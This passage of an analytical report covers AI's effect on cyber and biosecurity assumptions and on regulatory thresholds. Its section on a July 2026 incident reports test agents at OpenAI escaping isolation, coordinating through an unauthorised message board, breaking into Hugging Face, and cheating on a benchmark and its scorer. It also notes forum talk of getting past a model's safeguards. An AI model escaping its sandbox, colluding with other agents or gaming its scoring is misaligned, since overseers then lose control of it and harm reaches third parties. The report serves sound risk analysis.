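Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is more optimistic about existing code. It argues that attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of expert effort on a single flaw that automated tools missed, and that AI removes this advantage by making every flaw easy to find. This is plausible for people who update quickly, since each fix leaves attackers with fewer flaws to use, but each fix also reveals a flaw that attackers can still use against people who update slowly. Small projects may not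 benefit at all, because many lack access to the best models, as the OCaml maintainer has complained.

### Where updates cannot be fast

Owners of industrial control systems, medical devices and many connected household devices cannot update them on a weekly schedule. Xiao and colleagues point out that these owners may have to wait for a fixed maintenance period, depend on the manufacturer for new software or guarantee that the system keeps running. A hospital, for example, cannot restart a machine while a patient depends on it. Epoch's researchers are especially worried about router software and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months.

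The owners of these systems can still limit what an intruder can reach. They can also use virtual patching, which puts a filter in front of a vulnerable system to block known attacks, although the filter may miss attacks that take a different form.

The systems that are slowest to patch were never safe under the old assumption. A device that goes 90 days before installing a published fix would already have been exposed for 60 days to an attacker who needed a month to build an exploit. AI adds only about four weeks to that exposure, but it also lets many more people build the exploit, which matters more for these systems than the extra weeks.

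## Whether attacks have grown as the capability spread

Laboratory results such as Epoch's Firefox exploits show what attackers could do with a downloaded model, but not whether anyone has done it. Four quantities bear on that question:

- disclosed flaws, which are vulnerabilities that somebody has published, normally under a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software flaw;
- exploited flaws, which somebody has caught attackers using at least once;
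- intrusions, meaning break-ins at real organisations;
- damage, such as stolen money or interrupted services.

A rise in disclosed flaws may be good news, because software makers usually publish a flaw when they fix it. A rise in exploited flaws is worse, but it doesn't measure the harm done, since a single flaw may produce one victim or thousands. The best evidence of harm would be growth in intrusions or damage beyond the earlier trend, with signs that attackers had used AI. Flat figures would be evidence against such harm, as long as victims had enough time to notice and report attacks.

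### Disclosed flaws have doubled

Researchers and companies published 48,150 CVEs in 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the 2026 total at 97,664 by 14 November, though the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 a day earlier. The pace increased during the year. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (ITPro, 2026) gives a total of 67,000 by mid-September and a full-year forecast of 96,000, which the count passed with more than six weeks left.

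The growth in Microsoft's fixes started after January 2026, when it fixed 112 flaws, fewer than in January 2025. It fixed 206 in June, 622 in July and 1,411 in October, up from 172 in October 2025, according to IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%* (2026).

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Most of the flaws came from researchers and firms other than Anthropic, which VulnCheck credited with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. The exact share found with AI is unknown because CVE records have no standard label for such flaws.

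Attackers sometimes exploit flaws that AI helped find. An AI agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, with five more groups following within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Such attacks were unusual. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help and found evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was almost the same.

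### Exploited flaws rose later in the year

Three organisations publish counts of exploited flaws. The table converts them to monthly averages.

| Count of newly exploited flaws | 2025, per month | 2026, per month |
|---|---|---|
| CISA, the US government's official list | 20 | 25 to July, 39 from August to 27 November |
| VulnCheck | 74 | 83 to June, about 190 from July to mid-November |
| Google, all exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 to August |
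| Google, zero-days only | 8 | 11 to August |

*CISA KEV 2026* (2026), by the small IT firm KBY Technologies, counts the flaws CISA added to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA added 71 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 73 a year earlier, and 100 in the third quarter, compared with 51.

VulnCheck's catalogue shows a similar change. It gained 884 flaws in 2025, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), and 495 in the first half of 2026. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had reached 1,363 by mid-November. The catalogue therefore gained 868 flaws in the four and a half months after June, more than twice the monthly rate of the first half.

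The counts differ because the organisations accept different evidence. VulnCheck runs decoy servers, known as honeypots or canaries, and lists a flaw when it sees someone target that flaw on a decoy. In November it published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a health-record system, and set up decoys. Attacks began within a day. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers used eight OpenEMR flaws, none of which was on CISA's list by 4 December. CISA's list is therefore incomplete, while VulnCheck's count may grow partly because VulnCheck looks in more places.

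Exploitation was already increasing before the models of 2026. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of newly disclosed, severe flaws under attack rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Some increase in 2026 was therefore likely even if attackers had gained nothing from AI.

Attackers also had more published flaws to choose from. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws rose by 10% on the previous half-year while disclosures rose by 45%, so attackers exploited a smaller share of disclosed flaws. This is consistent with defenders finding flaws faster while attackers worked at about the same speed. After June the share levelled off at about 1.4% even though disclosures kept rising, which suggests that attackers had become more productive too. AI is a plausible reason, but the share could also have held steady if VulnCheck was monitoring more widely.

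Google's figures suggest that attackers gained most in exploiting N-days. Subtracting zero-days from the total leaves 2.5 exploited N-days a month in 2025 and seven a month in 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, as the patch-gap experiments would predict, but they do not claim to have observed this in most of these cases.

The figures on speed are mixed. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and Clubic reports that it has fallen further since. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication barely changed, at about 200 in the half-year. Individual cases can be much faster than the median, and attackers began using one GitLab flaw a day after its disclosure in September (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab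 Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*).

Attackers still exploit only a small share of disclosed flaws. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) counts 1,093 flaws in Microsoft's November release, of which only one was already under attack.

### Espionage with Claude and criminals' interest in GLM-5.2

The best-documented use of AI by attackers involved a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic banned the group's accounts. The group's use of AI is well established because Anthropic could see its requests, although outsiders have to rely on the company's reading of its own records.

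Nobody has such records for a model that runs on a criminal's own machine, so known cases will tend to involve closed models even if attackers prefer open-weight ones.

There is good evidence that hackers are interested in GLM-5.2, but not that they have used it in a particular attack. Within about a week of its release in June 2026, users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could get past its safeguards, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the discussions, also said that many of the AI-made exploits and malware found in real attacks were not very good. He thought criminals' skill with AI lagged behind their wish to use it.

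### What happened in "Black October"

Between 16 and 23 October 2026, five serious security problems became public, and some practitioners began to call the month "Black October". The most important was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Together called PHP2Shell, the flaws could let an outsider run code on a web server without a password. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that website owners could not fix them by changing their own code, because the flaws were in PHP itself.

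Defenders used AI to find these flaws. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, the security company Calif used OpenAI's models and Google's Wiz used Google's own. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both closed. Silcock, a software developer who says he is not a security expert, adds that an audit found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's maintainers set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to build an exploit. They in effect assumed that the flaw was too difficult to use, and that assumption failed within about two years.

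Details of the vulnerability leaked before the patch was ready, and the maintainers brought its release forward to 21 October. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it. The count later reached millions, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. The leak and the publicity would probably have attracted many of these attempts even if attackers had no AI.

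Attempts do not measure successful break-ins. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* gives the clearest account of what is confirmed:

- Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix. Amazon does not know how the attacker obtained the details.
- One campaign combined a PHP flaw with a Linux flaw and took control of 24 firewalls in four countries. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The firm that reported the campaign found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's computers, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.
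- Wiz had not seen a single complete, successful PHP2Shell attack in its own data.

*PHP exploitation in full force* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, said attackers had also breached a European government through PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how they had got in. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported on 27 October that the feared mass exploitation did not seem to have happened.

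Patching was not what prevented it, since 32.5 million PHP services still appeared to run vulnerable versions nearly a week after disclosure. That count may be too high, because some systems install a fix without changing their version number. Hacktron has a better explanation: an exploit for one PHP server rarely works on the next, so an attacker has to adapt it to each target. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models could do this in hours, but the open-weight models it tried could not. Hacktron sells AI-based security testing, so it has an interest in such findings. If they are right, though, attackers without access to a frontier model could make millions of attempts and still rarely succeed.

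GitLab, a service on which companies store and build software, had two flaws with similar causes. It fixed the first on 12 October in a release that covered 24 vulnerabilities, one of them rated 10, the maximum severity (Smith, 2026, *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine*). GitLab then detected attempts to exploit the first flaw. Attackers targeted the Alpine Linux project, which found no evidence that they had succeeded but rebuilt its system and reset every password. GitLab fixed the second flaw on 21 October, and by early November nobody had reported an attack on it.

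The other October cases add little evidence about attackers' AI. Attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software on home media servers running Plex, more than two months after Plex had released a fix. An attempted attack on Node.js, software for running web services, failed in all 50 laboratory replays. The weak security keys of eMudhra, a certificate company, led to no confirmed misuse.

### Damage, and who caused it

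| Case | Confirmed outcome | Attackers' use of AI | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage reported by Anthropic, 2025 | A few organisations breached | Established from Anthropic's records | Closed |
| PHP flaws | 24 firewalls taken over | Suspected | Unknown |
| GitLab flaws | Attempts, no confirmed breach | Not reported | – |
| Plex flaws | Home servers hijacked | Not reported | – |
| OpenEMR flaws | VulnCheck's decoys compromised | Not reported | – |
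| French supermarkets | Refrigeration sabotaged at about 700 shops | Not reported | – |

France blamed the supermarket sabotage, which did the most tangible damage of these cases, on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attacker had state backing and a political motive, and there is no public evidence that the attack depended on a new AI model. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Nobody has shown that AI was involved, and large thefts from such exchanges were happening long before capable AI models existed.

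None of these attacks has a confirmed link to an open-weight model. The claim that AI-enabled attacks arrived with October's incidents is so far mostly unsupported, since the confirmed uses of AI that month were by defenders.

Broader figures on intrusions are scarce. According to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026), the Russian security company Kaspersky reports that the number of its users who encountered exploits rose by 21% on Windows and 37% on Linux between the second and third quarters of 2026, though an encounter is not necessarily a break-in. CISA marked 28 of its 2026 additions as flaws that ransomware gangs use, compared with 29 in the same period of 2025. This is the best sign that ransomware, the main form of cybercrime, had not changed much, but CISA counts flaws rather than victims, and a gang can attack many more companies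 through the same flaw.

### Sanabria's argument about old flaws

The security analyst Adrian Sanabria argued in September, in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), that most criminals don't need new exploits because they can still make easy money from flaws that are years old. He accepted that criminals used AI to improve fraudulent emails, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks. But he had seen little evidence that they were using it to make zero-days, and no increase in zero-day use.

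Google's figures, published two weeks later, slightly contradict the last point. They show an increase from eight to 11 zero-days a month, which would happen by chance about one time in 30 if the cases were independent. But VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication, a rough measure of zero-day use, fell from about 128 per half-year in 2025 to 116 in the first half of 2026. Zero-day use had therefore risen only slightly, if at all, by the time he wrote.

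In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gives two possible reasons for the small change. AI may not yet be good enough to find important zero-days, or attackers may be using AI-found zero-days without anyone noticing. He considers the second less likely. The first became harder to believe in October, when closed models helped find the PHP flaws. A third possibility, which fits Sanabria's argument, is that most criminals do not try, because they have cheaper options.

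His claim about old flaws needs more qualification. Of the flaws CISA added to its list in 2026, 71% had CVE numbers from the same year, and the share from 2023 or earlier fell from 22% to 13%. CISA lists each flaw only once, so the list cannot show how much attackers still rely on old ones. It does show that attackers are taking up recent flaws faster than before. Sanabria was right that criminals do not depend on zero-days, but the evidence does not support fixing only the oldest flaws.

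### Anthropic's warning and Lambert's "fine"

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it warned that abilities like Mythos Preview's would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave no date or measure of severity, so a few months without severe consequences would not refute the warning. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, was more definite, saying it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states.

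The AI researcher Nathan Lambert took the opposite view a few weeks before the October disclosures. He wrote that if Mythos had become open-weight in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends, not a sudden change in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights were released.

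Lambert (2026) partly revised his argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by it but admits to being nervous about it. He doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes now facing the software industry. He thinks that so far technology companies have had to work harder on security, but public infrastructure has not failed.

The record to early December supports Lambert's description of what followed GLM-5.3. CISA made 70 additions from May through July and 121 from the start of September to 27 November. But no attacker is confirmed to have used an open-weight model to cause a disaster of the kind Wiblin described.

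It is weaker support for his claim about April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights appeared, defenders had spent more than four months repairing software with Mythos Preview and other models. If Mythos Preview's weights had been public from the start, attackers could have begun searching for flaws on the same day as defenders. Access to the model would have helped some defenders outside Project Glasswing, but they would still have needed time to install fixes. The restriction on Mythos Preview, which would seem unnecessary if Lambert is right, may therefore partly explain the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3.

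It is also too early to know how quiet those weeks were. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. If evidence of attacks with GLM-5.3 took VulnCheck's median of 80 days to appear, only half of it would have emerged by mid-November. Attacks that began in October could remain unknown until 2027.

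Other warnings are about models that do not exist yet. In September, a software developer writing on jyn.dev predicted that an open-weight GLM model would match GPT-6 Astra within a year, and that the risk of successful attacks on infrastructure would then be high. GLM-5.3's first three months provide little evidence for or against that forecast, because the model was well behind Astra on long attacks and, if Hacktron's tests are a guide, open-weight models still could not adapt a difficult exploit to a new target.

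## Assumptions about biology, model testing and legal thresholds

Others besides network defenders rely on limits to what AI can do. Biosecurity planners assume that beginners cannot do difficult laboratory work. AI developers assume that a model stays in its test environment. European law presumes that a model needs closer supervision once its training has used a certain amount of computing. The assumption about beginners has held up best so far. An unreleased model broke the assumption about test environments.

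### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the practical work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. Both groups worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, with no technical instruction from staff. The tasks involved a harmless virus. The models ran without the filters that normally screen biology questions, so filtering did not affect the results.

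Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, which did not have AI. Such small numbers are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. When the researchers planned the trial, they expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

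After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference, but they put the probability that it helped at 86%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These analyses deserve less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers decided to pool the results only after few people finished. Still, they suggest that a modest benefit is more likely than none and that a very large one is unlikely.

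### Written tests show a much larger effect

In tests of models released up to October 2025, AISI found that the best ones scored up to 60% higher than people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions and almost 90% higher on questions about failed experiments. AI also helped people without a scientific background write laboratory instructions that could work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly large benefit when novices used AI to answer written questions.

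| Study | What novices did | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74–2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written biology tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy | 2.63–6.87 |
| AISI | Writing workable instructions | 4.7 times the odds | 2.8–7.9 |

The last figure makes the effect look larger than it is because it compares odds rather than probabilities. If 20% of people using only the internet had written workable instructions, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 54% of people using AI had done so.

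Part of the difference between written and practical results may come from how beginners use the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices scored about half as high as the models alone. Someone who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may ask the wrong question or reject the right advice.

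The evidence on whether heavier AI use helps is inconsistent. In the trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory work. That could mean the model helped them, or that people whose experiments were going well had more reason to keep asking it questions.

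### Why practical skill spreads more slowly

An AI agent attacking software can do the whole task itself, find out within seconds whether an attempt worked, and produce an exploit that others can copy. In a laboratory, a person still has to do the work by hand and may wait days to learn that it failed, and the next person has to learn the same techniques. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that participants needed to watch somebody do the work.

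Building a biological weapon also requires many steps to succeed in sequence. Olvera calculates in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if each of seven steps had a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven would be less than 1%. Olvera argues that the overall chance would remain very low even with help on some of the steps.

Because the chances at each step are multiplied together, the total rises sharply if AI helps at every step. If AI raised the chance at each step by the trial's factor of 1.42, from 50% to 71%, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to 9%. If it helped with only two steps, the total would be 1.6%. Olvera's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that AI helps mainly with research and planning. That assumption fits the evidence from 2025 but may not remain true. The calculation also allows only one attempt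 at each step, while a patient group with enough materials could try again.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this. Over half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, a skill usually learned from a mentor, although the researchers had expected beginners to struggle with it. But very few people in either group completed the core sequence, and the trial supplied the laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. Planners can strengthen controls on laboratories and materials regardless of how beginners' skills change.

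### Why the trial cannot settle the question for 2026

The models in the trial often gave bad advice, and later models may not. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a workable plan, and 12 of those completed the task. The success rate in the practical stage was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

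If all 60 had followed a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who planned well may also have worked more carefully. But it shows that better advice could produce a larger effect even if participants' manual skill did not improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Measuring how much beginners would gain from this would take another trial, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one with 2026 models.

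The delay in publishing results is a problem in itself. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. Open-weight models now take about that long to catch up with closed ones, so models comparable in general ability to those in the trial were probably available to download by the time planners could read the result.

Repeating the trial would be worth the cost if the result could change decisions. The first one cost $1.9 million, according to a METR (2026) post by someone who worked on the trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of a fivefold effect with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

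Developers have taken precautions without waiting for another trial. OpenAI already treats the GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, a level it defines by meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, but this doesn't prove that a novice could succeed. The claim that novices cannot do the work is therefore neither proven nor disproven for 2026 models.

Parts of biology that take place entirely on computers may change faster. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only partial information to limit misuse. In October, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduced a test of whether agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. Withholding information will stop protecting these tools if coding agents become good enough to rebuild them, and the need for laboratory skill won't delay this.

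### The intrusion at Hugging Face

When developers test a model's hacking skills, they use an isolated environment and reduce the model's safeguards so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The model is therefore least restrained when its developer knows least about it, so safety depends on the isolation.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models being tested at OpenAI in July 2026 got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July and a technical report on 26 August (OpenAI, 2026).

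Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' actions. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents developed a way to cheat on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities, within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scoring worked.

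OpenAI had therefore relied on a second assumption, that each agent worked alone. A test of one agent in one environment would not have shown what hundreds of agents could do by sharing their discoveries.

The assumptions had also failed well before July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the intrusion, and called it a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments.

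The evidence about those earlier weeks comes mostly from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their work therefore supports the account of the attack much better than the account of what OpenAI knew beforehand. But OpenAI had little reason to invent missed warnings, which make it look worse.

A developer testing its own model cannot count on a lag, as a hospital or a bank can, because the model under test is the first to have the ability. The estimate is then just the time until a frontier model has the ability, and the developer may not know that it does until the test. Developers are therefore safer planning for an escape, with limited access to shared systems and monitoring that can stop a test quickly, than relying on isolation alone.

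### Less time for outside testers

Outside testers might notice such problems before a release, but they have less and less time to look. Some had only days with a new model when they previously had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the intrusion became public. Testers often share one connection to the model with a usage limit, so they may run out of requests before finishing a large test.

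Good tests also cost more as models improve. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, considered building a harder cyber benchmark from unpublished flaws, known as zero-days. Its chief executive said a single zero-day could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against governments. Twenty zero-days would cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as the whole biology trial. The alternative is to reuse public flaws, which may be in a model's training data.

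Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with developers because access is voluntary. He attributed the short deadlines and limited access to this. A law that guaranteed access could help with both, although it would not make difficult tests quicker.

Some tests take too long to fit into a release schedule. Developers launched four frontier models during the eight weeks of the biology trial. METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using faster benchmark tests for each model in between. If a trial found that a closed model's safeguards were too weak, the developer could still strengthen them. METR notes that this reasoning doesn't apply to irreversible releases, which include published weights. An open-weight model would need its trial before the weights were published, and Kimi K3's 11 days as a hosted service would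 have been far too short for one.

Testing before release also misses harm that happens earlier, as it did at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a dangerous model can cause harm during training or internal tests. He is right that outsiders should start testing sooner. But they would need access to unfinished models, and each additional person or computer with access makes those models harder to isolate.

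### The EU's 10^25 threshold

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models need the closest attention. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

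Compute has practical advantages as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. A threshold that costs tens of millions of dollars to reach also spares small developers. Because the Act only creates a presumption, a developer can argue that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users.

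The EU's compute threshold becomes a less accurate filter as training becomes more efficient. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, just over twice the threshold. If the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, an equally capable model drops below the threshold after about eight months. If it falls tenfold a year, the model does so after about four months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half the threshold amount.

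Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order of capability. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, a less capable model released about five months earlier. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where additional compute was bringing larger gains. GPT-5 was probably still above 10^25, so the presumption would have covered it. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs, which affects what it can do.

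The Act allows for some of this. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it can adopt without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The wait for objections could therefore last six months, which is about as long as an open-weight model takes to catch up with the frontier.

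It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Commission would have to lower it every year to keep covering models as capable as GPT-4, and the law would soon apply to many small developers whose models add nothing to what people can already download. To cover only the leading models, it would have to raise the threshold as companies spend more on training.

The Act's definition points towards the second course, since high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In Toner's terms, this is a frontier target. But last spring's best model may be enough to build a browser exploit, and a rule that follows the frontier would eventually stop covering that model.

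Other rules address capabilities directly. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to define measurable risk levels based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. These rules correct part of the problem, but compute still determines which models they apply to. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

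### From High to Critical in seven months

A capability threshold can become outdated quickly too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. At High, a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. At Critical, a model presents a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development.

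OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber security on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical 208 days later, on 1 September. The first rating was a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached High, and the true interval could be shorter. A company or regulator that reviewed its rules once a year could have missed the whole period in which High was the highest rating OpenAI had given a model in cyber security.

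OpenAI's framework required security controls during development for models rated High, but it required full safeguards at that stage only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so serious harm occurred during development before the framework required those full safeguards. A developer would do better to apply them when a model approaches the Critical threshold, because its tests may not show exactly when the model crosses it.

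### Whether government review covers open-weight models

The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models. As of early August 2026, it did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web. Those are the models whose release nobody can reverse. A voluntary American scheme would also have limited influence over the leading open-weight developers, most of which are in China.

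American officials test these models, but usually after anyone can download them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. It found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Defenders can use the finding as a warning, but it came too late to affect the release.

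The British and American institutes' test of Kimi K3 shows that an earlier review is possible. But the test depended on Moonshot's schedule, and the institutes had no power to delay the release of the weights.

The EU's law reaches further on paper. It exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they have high-impact capabilities, and developers outside Europe must comply if they offer their models there. The Commission can demand information, impose fines and order a model off the European market, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.
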